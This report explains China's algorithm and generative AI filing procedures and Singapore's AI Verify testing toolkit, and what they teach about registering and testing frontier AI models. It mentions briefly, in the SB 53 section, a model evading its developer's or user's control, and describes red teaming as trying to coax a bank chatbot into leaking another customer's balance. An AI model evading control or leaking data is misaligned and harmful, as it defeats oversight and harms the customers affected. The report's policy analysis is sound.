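# China's Algorithm Filing and Singapore's AI Testing Toolkits: Lessons for Overseeing Frontier Models

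## What registration and standardised testing are meant to tell a government

In 2022 China and Singapore each began to gather standard information about AI systems. China requires companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator, and since 2023 it has applied a stricter procedure to public generative AI services, including chatbots. Singapore publishes free software and guidance that companies can use voluntarily to test their own systems. Legislators elsewhere are now debating whether to register the most capable AI models or test them against a common standard, and the two schemes offer them some practical experience.

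### Frontier models and what governments know about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models count changes as the technology advances, so a law that regulates them has to specify which ones it covers. California enacted such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any further training after the first run.

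Legislators use computing power here as a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what worries them. In *AI Model Registries*, a proposal for national registers of frontier models, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) wrote that capability tests would be the ideal criterion but were not yet good enough. They instead used proxies: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the computing power and the amount of training data. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, identify two weaknesses in any such threshold. A developer could train several models just below it and combine their outputs, and a smaller model may turn out to be dangerous anyway. California partly addresses this with a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027.

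The argument for registering these models starts from how little governments know about them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) pointed out that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative models. Even the companies could only guess at what their competitors had.

A government would want to know that a model exists, ideally before the public starts using it, and who is responsible for it. Company registers require an agent who can accept legal papers because an authority cannot take an unknown party to court. The government would also want to know what the model can do, because officials cannot apply export controls or a ban on biological weapons to a capability they don't know about. It would want to know how the developer tests the model, monitors it after release and protects it from theft.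 Since developers keep modifying models after release, it would also want to know when any of this changes. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. California instead requires a new public report whenever a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

### Registration, licensing and ways of checking

Registration requires people to tell an authority that something exists and to give set facts about it. People who start a company register it, for example, and the registrar does not judge whether the business is a good idea. Under licensing, someone may not begin until an authority has approved. A doctor needs a licence before treating patients, and can lose it.

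The line between registration and licensing is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hadfield and colleagues propose only registration, but they would also make it unlawful to use an unregistered model and would deregister developers who file inadequate or deceptive information. This would give the register real force, although the authority still could not refuse an honest and complete entry because it disliked the model. McKernon and colleagues argue against building licensing into a register for now because they think AI safety standards are too immature to enforce with confidence.

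A government can also impose licensing without calling it that. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public temporarily lost access to them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime.

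Neither registration nor licensing determines who does the checking. In self-assessment, the responsible party examines its own work. In outside testing, someone else examines it. Certification goes further, with a recognised body attesting that something meets a published standard, as with the organic label on a carton of eggs. That standard must separate a pass from a fail, whereas an outside test may simply produce a list of defects, as a house survey does.

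Developers know their own models best and can test them earliest, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise but insists they do not replace internal safety processes. Guha and colleagues favour outside audits but want the government to oversee the auditors. They warn that an audit may be only a rubber stamp when standards are loose and the audited company pays for it.

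### What a test consists of

In a process check, an assessor examines how an organisation works by reviewing its documents. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, for example, an assessor could ask whether it has a written policy on what it tells customers about the chatbot, and ask to see it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the core of Singapore's scheme, includes a very similar check, with the policy document as the evidence.

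A technical test, by contrast, requires the assessor to run the system. The assessor might send the chatbot five hundred questions about accounts and count the wrong answers. If the assessor can put the same fixed set of questions to other chatbots, the test is a benchmark. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave. They might try to coax the chatbot into revealing another customer's balance, changing tactics each time it refuses.

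*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between testing with fixed inputs and dynamic, adversarial testing. A benchmark lets an authority compare two models on equal terms, but a developer who knows the questions can prepare a model for them, and old questions become too easy as models improve. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues already considered the capability benchmarks for existing frontier models obsolete. Red teaming can find failures that fixed questions miss, but the results depend on who attacks and for how long, so two red-team reports are hard to compare.

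Either method can form part of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could cause severe harm, such as through a cyberattack, or give someone serious help in causing it. In industry usage, however, "evals" are most often benchmarks, which can cover any subject, so a developer can truthfully report a long list of evaluations without having tested for any dangerous capability.

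### The two systems

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs both Chinese filing systems. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* traces it to May 2011, when it began as the State Internet Information Office, and describes it as both regulator and censor. The CAC is also a Communist Party office, and now serves as the executive arm of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* follows this dual identity through several changes of name. A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which means it can influence what the public thinks or does. The CAC opened the algorithm registry in March 2022, under rules for the recommendation algorithms that decide what appears in a user's feed. The generative AI filing followed under 2023 rules and is stricter,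 with the authorities testing the service themselves. An application that only calls a model already filed goes through a lighter local registration.

Singapore's counterpart is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which leads the country's AI testing work. With the Personal Data Protection Commission, it developed AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that a minister launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 May 2022. Participation is voluntary. A company completes process checks under 11 governance principles, runs technical tests on its own system, and can show the resulting report to customers and partners. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe. By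 then, ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank, had tried it or commented on it. In June 2023 IMDA made the code open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit company that it wholly owns, to build a community around the tools. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reported more than 50 general members at the start, including Adobe, Meta and the Chinese company SenseTime. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes the scheme as part of a light-touch approach to AI regulation.

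A company that files an algorithm in China must write an *anquan* (安全) self-assessment. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators usually choose "security", though "safety" would do as well, as Sheehan notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). English readers who see "safety assessment" are likely to think of accidents or weapons, but the Chinese state's concept also includes political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key aspects of it "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

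### Six questions for any scheme

China's compulsory filing system, run by a censor, and Singapore's free toolkit for businesses are awkward to compare, but six questions apply to both. The table applies the same questions to California's SB 53, a law written specifically for frontier models.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the scheme cover? | It may miss the systems that matter most | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with fuller duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
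| What must they hand over? | This is what the authority learns and the public may not | From large developers, summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, by default every three months; from all, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| What does the public see? | Outsiders can check only what they can read | A report on each new model and, from large developers, a framework for managing catastrophic risk; developers may redact trade secrets and security details |
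| Who checks? | A developer's word may be the only evidence | Large developers assess their own models and disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| What happens when the system changes? | An old entry may describe a model no longer in use | A new report for a substantially modified model |
| What follows from failure? | Without consequences, a duty is close to a request | Civil penalties |

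The last question covers both companies that fail to file and companies that file but then do badly on a test, since a scheme may punish one and ignore the other. "Who checks?" also needs care, because a clerk can confirm that a form is complete without establishing that its contents are true.

### Why frontier risk lay outside both designs

SB 53 also gives a usable definition of the harms people mean by frontier risk. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

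Neither China nor Singapore designed its scheme to oversee frontier models. Both schemes were in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The origins of China's rules go back to 2017, when the Party turned on ByteDance, whose news and media apps let algorithms decide what users read. Sheehan ranks control of information first among the rules' aims, ahead of addressing social and economic harms, such as scheduling software that exploits delivery workers, and leading the world in AI. The legal trigger fits the main aim. It covers a popular video feed but, on the face of it, not a far more capable model that a company uses only for its own research, because that model has no audience. Chinese experts do discuss wider dangers, but in other documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a comprehensive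 account of how they understand AI risks. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC, which exists to control online content, would keep its leading role once regulation reached frontier research.

Singapore started from the needs of ordinary businesses. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit could not test generative AI or language models at the time. It handled models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as those a bank might use to screen loan applications. IMDA has since moved on to chatbots and similar products, but its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability* concentrates on five everyday risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. These are sensible concerns for a bank with a chatbot, but they do not include help with building a weapon.

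Guha and colleagues use "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that does not fit the harm it is supposed to remedy. Neither country's scheme should be called mismatched for ignoring harms it was never meant to cover. The fairer test is how well each scheme serves its own purpose, and then whether its parts could serve another. Sheehan thinks the parts of China's scheme could, because the same disclosure tools can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another. A standard form can record a model's computing power as easily as the purpose of a news feed, but a trigger based on public influence would have to be replaced before it could identify a dangerous model that the public does not use.

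## China's 2022 algorithm registry

China's registry is based on rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them jointly with the market regulator and the ministries for industry and public security. The CAC's online filing system opened the same day, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Most of the rules govern how platforms behave. Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations", let users switch off personalised recommendations, and refrain from charging some customers unreasonably more because of their shopping habits. Only a few articles cover filing, but they gave the CAC a list of influential algorithms and the companies behind them.

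### Who must file, and when

The rules cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, or dispatch work. Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, English translation by Stanford University's DigiChina) requires companies using these algorithms to file only if their services meet the public-opinion test, which the rules do not define.

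In practice, companies borrow a definition from a 2018 regulation on security assessments. *企业如何正确认识算法备案*, a note for companies by two Chinese lawyers, Wang and Yang, explains that the definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), even as side features of another product. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. Wang and Yang advise companies to read the definition broadly, since almost any service that supplies information to the public might count.

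The registry's first entries included the algorithm that Meituan, a delivery company, uses to assign meal orders to riders, which few people would think of as a channel for public opinion. A vague trigger for filing lets a regulator cover services that the drafters did not foresee, but companies have trouble knowing whether they must file. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the legal problems of the filing duty, Liu (2025) expects companies and officials to disagree about its scope.

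A company that meets the test must file within ten working days of launch. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The CAC or its provincial office then has thirty working days to respond. If the papers are complete, the regulator issues a filing number and publishes the entry; otherwise, it refuses and explains why. The company must display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information. It must correct the entry within ten working days if the filed information changes, and cancel it within twenty working days of closing the service.

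On paper, the registry requires registration rather than a license, because the service is already running when the company files and the only stated ground for refusal is missing paperwork. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), who compare the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, call the Chinese system "pre-market approval". That description is hard to reconcile with Article 24. The official Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), also counts the filing period from the day the service begins. The phrase fits the later, stricter procedure for generative AI, which Pi and colleagues discuss under the same name.

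Pi and colleagues report, however, that some app stores, on the regulator's instructions, have removed non-compliant apps and now ask for a filing number before listing a new one. In practice, a company that depends on those stores cannot launch first and file later, although Article 24 allows it. Chinese legal scholars disagree about how to classify filing. Some regard it as a licence in substance, others as official confirmation, notification, or simply record-keeping. Liu prefers record-keeping, partly because officials check the form of the documents and not the merits of the algorithm.

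### Security assessment and penalties

Article 27 requires services that meet the public-opinion test to undergo a security assessment under other state rules, in addition to the self-assessment in the filing. Article 28 allows the authorities, including the CAC, to go beyond the filing by assessing and inspecting services themselves, setting deadlines for fixing problems, and demanding technical help and data from the company. Officials must keep trade secrets they learn confidential.

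Authorities first warn or publicly criticize a company that fails to file and order it to correct the failure by a deadline. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they suspend "information updates" on the service and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). A company that obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material loses the filing and risks the same suspension and fine. The fines for failing to file apply only where no higher law sets a penalty. Other legislation sets the penalties for skipping a security assessment.

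Even the maximum fine would be trivial for Tencent or ByteDance, but the suspension could hurt them badly, because a news or video feed that cannot add new items loses most of its value within a day or so. Removal from an app store would also hurt, so the size of the fine is a poor guide to how seriously companies take the duty.

### The extension to generated media

"Deep synthesis" is China's legal term for technology that generates or alters images, video, voices and similar content, including deepfakes. Rules in force since January 2023 brought it into the same registry under the same public-opinion test. The 2022 rules apply to whoever offers a service to users but, as Liu points out, not to a developer who only designed the algorithm. The deep synthesis rules extend the filing requirement to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service.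 The registry thus began to cover companies that make models but have no public product of their own.

### What the public sees

The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022. Its list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is a table that gives each algorithm's name, type, company, product, main use and filing number. According to the entry for the news app of NetEase, an internet company, the algorithm uses a user's past clicks and matching tags to choose stories for phone notifications.

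Each row has a short public description, usually a single page with six fields. The video platform Youku reproduces its own entries in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. Besides the filing number, they list the algorithm's name, type, basic principle, operating mechanism, area of use and purpose.

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first batch and found almost no meaningful detail in it. Their example is "hot search", the ranked list of trending topics on the microblogging platform Weibo, which influences what much of the country talks about on a given day. According to the filing, Weibo scores a topic roughly like this:

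score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

A topic rises if many people search for it, post about it and share it, and the coefficient adjusts the total for how users interact with it. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. The filing omits how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, and how it calculates the coefficient. An outsider would need these details to check a ranking.

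The formula also has no term for human editors, although the 2022 rules require platforms to set up "mechanisms for manual intervention" and to show content with the right values in prominent places, including hot search. Another article forbids platforms to manipulate topic lists or control hot search to influence public opinion. Readers of the public entry cannot tell whether a topic disappeared because interest faded, because an editor intervened as the rules require, or because someone broke the rules.

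Some entries are fuller. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, wrote several paragraphs, which the Pekingnology newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* translates in full. Douyin lists the information it uses, including a user's device, location, clicks, likes and viewing time. A model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each video, and the app then ranks the videos, spreads them out and applies unspecified "intervention". To prevent an "information cocoon", it mixes in some random videos and some from categories the user seldom watches. The entry describes a fair amount of the design, but not enough for a reader to test it. Liu attributes the unevenness between entries to the rules, which largely let companies decide what to publish.

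### What the regulator sees

Sheehan and Du found better evidence in the registry's user manual, a PDF anyone could download from the filing site. Its screenshots show the forms companies fill in, and most of the information they enter is never published.

The company first provides details about itself and its product, including the number of monthly active users and whether people must register under their real names. It then enters the algorithm's version number, the date it went online and a description of up to 200 characters, and declares whether the inputs include biometric or identity information. It can also name each open-source and in-house dataset used for training. Finally, it uploads the self-assessment and the text for publication, each as a file of up to 20 megabytes.

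The dataset fields are the most interesting part for regulating AI models, but the two accounts of them differ. Sheehan and Du present the list of datasets and their sources as a requirement, while Pekingnology, working from the same manual, reports that this part is optional. Pekingnology's account is more specific on this point, so the CAC may not hold a complete record of what Chinese companies trained their algorithms on.

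In 2022, outsiders did not know what the self-assessment contained. Sheehan and Du wrote that it might have been cursory or comprehensive, and that it might have concerned censorship, technical attacks or both. Later sources give some of the details. Pi and colleagues describe separate templates for seven categories of algorithm. Those for recommendation and ranking mainly cover bias, manipulation and users' freedom of choice. Those for generative AI put national security, misinformation and harmful output first. A guide from the city of Guangzhou's Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists two further documents, a signed commitment and a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. Officials must approve the company's details before it can file an algorithm.

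### Did Beijing obtain source code?

When the first list came out, international media reported that China's internet giants had shared details of their "prized algorithms" with the state. Taipei Times (2022) warned that this might compromise corporate secrets, but said it was unclear how much of their underlying software the companies had privately revealed. Some observers concluded that the government now had direct access to the code.

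The evidence does not support the claim that the registry gave the government the algorithms' code. The manual shows no field for uploading code, and a 200-character description is too short to contain it. Zhai Wei, a competition-law specialist in Shanghai, told the newspaper that the CAC requires only basic information, although it might ask for more when investigating a suspected data violation. He also said that the companies had submitted much more than the public list contained, including business secrets. Sheehan and Du likewise conclude that the registry did not give the government the code.

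The registry almost certainly does not routinely collect source code, but the CAC could still have seen it. Some doubt remains because the manual has no screenshots of the pages on "algorithm strategy" and on risks and their prevention. Article 28 would also let inspectors demand technical material that the form leaves out, and the public might never hear of it.

Officials may have struggled to understand even the information they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff used metaphors and simple language to make themselves understood by CAC officials. This is a second-hand account of one meeting, and engineers simplify things for most people, but it suggests that the regulator lacked people at that meeting who could question a technical answer. More than three years later, Pi and colleagues still could not establish how officials verify submissions or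 whether they have the capacity to do so. If officials cannot verify them, a self-assessment gives about as much assurance as the company's word.

### The entry beside a model card

AI developers outside China have their own short form of disclosure, the model card, which describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the format. Sheehan and Du compare model cards with the registry, and the table compares them with both halves of a Chinese filing.

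| | Public entry | Confidential filing | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | A few general sentences | A short description and some settings | Often the architecture |
| Training data | No set field | Names and sources of datasets, perhaps optional | Often described |
| Personal data | No set field, though some companies mention it | Declarations on biometric and identity information | Often described |
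| Measured performance | None | None on the pages the manual shows | Basic results, often compared across groups of people |
| Security | None | Self-assessment report | Sometimes |
| Readers | Anyone | The authorities | Experts and the public |

The confidential filing and the model card have much in common, but they differ most in who gets to judge risk. If a developer publishes error rates by sex or ethnic group, readers can decide whether the gaps between groups are acceptable. Chinese users get no such figures, and the government keeps the assessment of risk to itself. An early draft of the 2022 rules barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but DigiChina notes that the final version dropped those words.

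Model cards are usually voluntary, and developers write them without anyone checking. The Chinese filing is compulsory, and the authority behind it can carry out inspections, which is an advantage if the authority knows what to look for.

### Thin disclosure or first map

The registry's public entries are vague, and its confidential ones rely on companies' self-assessments, which CAC officials may not understand. Sheehan and Du accept most of these criticisms but still think the registry is useful. Before it existed, they argue, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". A rough list of the important algorithms shows a regulator where its information is missing, and the filing system gives it a way to demand more. They compare the registry with China's early efforts to control the internet, which many outsiders thought clumsy and futile until the government gradually learned enough to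 make them work.

Later developments support the second view, at least as it applies to the regulator. The CAC extended the registry to generated media, then based its procedure for generative AI partly on the same filing duty. It now has different templates for different algorithms, and in 2025 it added the duty to label AI-generated content to its existing procedures. A draft published in December 2025 would require registration for AI services that imitate human companions. Pi and colleagues describe this growth as "regulatory scaffolding", since the CAC could add each new demand without building a new system. But these additions show only that the CAC has asked for more information, and nobody outside the agency knows whether it has learned to use that information better.

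The dismissive view has held up better where the public is concerned. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC still released its lists as Word documents, which users had to download and compile themselves because the site had no proper search. Douyin explained its recommendations at greater length on its own website. Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that this site appeared months after the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of algorithms in November 2024. Yicai's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* reports that the campaign also led Douyin to let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu to add an "Explore More" button.

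No public evidence connects the registry to these changes, although a regulator that knows which algorithms exist can target a campaign better. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that Chinese officials routinely order the big platforms to change their internal practices, and they need no registry to do that.

The lists have been somewhat useful to outsiders as a directory. Pi and colleagues used them to trace which companies were building generative AI and how quickly the field grew. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before its model drew worldwide attention, but the entry had no field for how capable its models were.

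## How a generative AI service gets approved in China

A Chinese company with a new chatbot must enter it in the algorithm registry, much as it would a news feed. If the chatbot is for the public, the company must then complete a second procedure, the generative AI filing, in which officials test the chatbot before it launches. The law describes only the first procedure in detail, and officials developed the second in practice, so most of what outsiders know about the filing comes from lawyers, consultants and local governments that guide companies through it.

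### What the Interim Measures cover

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, three months after publishing a draft. Article 2, in AGORA's translation (2023), applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The agencies narrowed the draft's scope after public comment.

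The exemption depends on who uses a model, not on what it can do, but "public" covers more than finished consumer products. Article 22 includes services that offer a model through an API, which lets other software send it requests. A practitioners' guide by Cui, Fan and colleagues (2026), *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, warns that a beta test counts if it is open to the public at large. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, draws on interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the procedure. Some industry insiders suggested that the authorities also included certain products meant only for business customers.

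Article 17 requires a service that meets the public-opinion test to undergo a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, which allow a company to file up to ten working days after launch. It does not mention official tests of the model or approval before launch. Article 19 lets the authorities inspect services and requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Under Article 21, the authorities can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

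### Two filings for one chatbot

Chinese lawyers call the two filing requirements "dual filing". A company submits the older algorithm filing online to the central CAC and the newer generative AI filing on paper to the CAC office in its province. Bit Wise found that the algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the generative AI filing involved several cycles of official testing.

In a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms, the search and ranking parts need only the algorithm filing, but the generative part needs the generative AI filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Most generative models also go through the algorithm filing, because the deep synthesis rules cover them too. For its ERNIE model, Baidu made the generative AI filing and two algorithm filings, one for its consumer app and website and one for the version it sells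 to businesses.

The CAC began publishing successful filings under the second procedure in a separate list, without ever announcing the procedure as a new system. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### From the first phone call to the filing number

Suppose a Beijing company builds a chatbot by fine-tuning an open-source model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Cui and colleagues expect the groundwork to take about five months. The company would spend one month cleaning its data and writing questions the model should refuse, two months training and evaluating the model, and two more adjusting it, adding filters and testing it internally. It can complete the algorithm filing at the same time.

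The generative AI filing begins with a phone call to the CAC's Beijing office. Officials email the company a form asking for basic information, and the company returns it with a description of the model. When its turn comes, officials call the company in for a test, and only companies that pass receive the application form. Guangdong also holds a preliminary test, while Shanghai gives companies the application papers at first contact. Bit Wise's sources disagreed in 2024 about whether the company or the CAC starts the procedure. According to Cui and colleagues, either can.

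On the application form, the company must state what its chatbot does, whom it serves, and whether people will use it in settings such as medicine, psychological counselling or critical infrastructure. The company must also state whether it built on a filed model, where its training data came from, how much there was, and what computing power runs the service. Cui and colleagues do not list among these requirements the computing power used in training, which California uses to define a frontier model.

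The company attaches five documents:

1. A security self-assessment report, covering the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards. It ends with a judgement on whether the service complies with the Measures and what risks remain. Companies follow a national standard, which CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* translates.
2. A service agreement, which sets out users' rights, the handling of their data and a way to complain.
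3. Annotation rules, the instructions for the people who label the training data.
4. A keyword list, with at least 10,000 terms that the service will block.
5. A set of test questions. The chatbot must refuse some of them and answer others, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything sensitive.

The company also gives the authorities working accounts. Guangdong asks for twenty, ten with the safety filters on and ten with them off. The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model produces when no keyword blocks a question or hides an answer. An overseer of frontier models would want the same access, because a filter can hide an ability the model still has.

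The provincial office checks the company's documents and runs technical tests. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company revises its documents or retrains the model and resubmits. This can take several rounds. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies, a common cause of delay is that the chatbot does not match its paperwork. For example, the test version may lack a safeguard described in the assessment.

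An application that satisfies the province goes to the central CAC, which brings in experts, asks the industry and police authorities for their opinions, and tests the model again. If the application fails at this stage, the company has to apply again. A company that passes receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

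No rule guarantees how long the process takes. Sabio reports that a full generative AI filing can take several months, particularly if the model needs repeated testing. With the groundwork, a company could need most of a year to get from its first work on its data to launch. A company that already has a trained model and clean records would need less time.

Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, as it does with other online platforms. Companies must reassess a service after a material update and file any changes to the information they gave. The CAC reported only one such change for September and October 2026 in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), when the list held more than 1,200 services. Developers update chatbots far more often than that, so most updates either do not require a filing change or do not appear in the notice.

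Companies have a reason to file besides avoiding punishment, because some local governments pay those that complete the filing. Beijing's economic development zone offers a million yuan (about $140,000) to each company with a new generative AI filing, and Hangzhou reimburses up to half that amount, depending on what the company spent on model evaluation.

### Applications that call a filed model

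Many companies offer AI services without training a model. A travel agency might build an assistant that sends each customer's question to a filed model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and shows the answer. The agency needs only a local registration with its provincial CAC office.

A service that uses an already filed model submits a form, proof of which model it uses, its user agreement and privacy policy, its safety rules, a keyword list, test questions and a test account. It does not need a security self-assessment report. The provincial office still runs a technical test, and a successful applicant gets a "launch number" instead of a filing number. Official accounts differ on who gives final approval. The CAC's notice assigns registration to local offices, but the Guangzhou guide describes a single process for filing and registration, in which the province forwards the documents to the central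 CAC.

According to Sabio, a company using this lighter route can write its own standing instructions for a filed model and often also let it look up the company's documents. The company will usually need the full filing if it changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or runs its own copy of an open-source model. An application that calls an unfiled foreign model generally cannot use local registration either.

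| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A video feed or search engine | A chatbot on the company's own or a modified model | An app that calls a filed model unchanged |
| First office | Central CAC, online | Provincial CAC | Provincial CAC |
| Self-assessment report | Yes | Yes, with test results | No |
| Official test | None required | Provincial, then central | Provincial |
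| Time of filing | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch | In practice, before launch |

This arrangement saves the CAC from re-examining a model for every application built on it. It also steers companies towards Chinese models. In 2024 a senior CAC official told the *Financial Times* that foreign device makers faced a "difficult and long process" on their own but a simple one with an approved Chinese model, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

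### New categories and pending reforms in 2026

In July 2026 the CAC published its first list of on-device services, which run a model on the phone itself. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) names Apple and Samsung alongside Huawei, Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and ZTE. Apple's filing was only for iPhones, and Yicai reported in November that the company had completed another for iPads and laptops. A filing thus covers particular devices, and a company may have to file again to offer its service on another kind of device.

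The other new category is human-like interactive services, such as AI companions. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, explain that the rules, in force since July 2026, cover products that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service or work assistants. A provider must submit a security assessment to its provincial office when the service launches, when new technology changes it significantly, when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and when it may threaten national security or the public interest. The first such service completed its generative AI filing in September or October.

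The user thresholds let the authorities review a companion service again if it grows after launch. The Interim Measures have no equivalent for an ordinary chatbot, even if it grows from a thousand users to fifty million. A law on frontier models could also use thresholds to trigger another review, though it would probably need to base them on something other than user numbers.

Separate rules on ethics review, in force since March 2026, apply to AI research by universities, institutes and companies in China, so they cover some of the work that Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts. An internal committee reviews each project. Outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk work, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. According to Xie and colleagues, a service can skip the expert review if it has already completed a filing that included an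 ethics review. Neither the committee nor the experts have to test what a model can do.

The full filing has changed less. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and cut companies' costs. Local registration, which Bit Wise's account does not mention, now handles some of this work. A service's eligibility for it depends on whether the company has altered the model, not on how much harm the model could do.

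Legislation may bring a larger reform. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on an AI law, according to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The government also approved work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft of the law has appeared. A model law, drafted under the leadership of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator and explicit licences for high-risk activities, but it has no legal force.

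### Registration or licensing

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about how closely the generative AI filing resembles a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, in lawyers' experience, many AI firms were "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. On Zhang's account, the filing mainly gives the government information, while on Sheehan's it lets the government decide which models the public may use.

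The text of the Measures supports Zhang. Article 17 refers to filing, and under Article 23 providers must separately obtain "administrative permits" where other laws require them. The drafters therefore had a term for a licence and did not use it for the filing.

The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. They described officials testing a model before launch and sending it back for more training until they were satisfied. Bit Wise concluded that regulators can keep a service offline if they dislike how it handles prohibited content or other safety issues. This evidence is limited because the lawyers contradicted one another on several points and the procedure kept changing. Zhang may also be right about many firms, since a large number then needed only the algorithm filing. Her description fits app developers who use local registration today better than Sheehan's does, although they also face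 a test.

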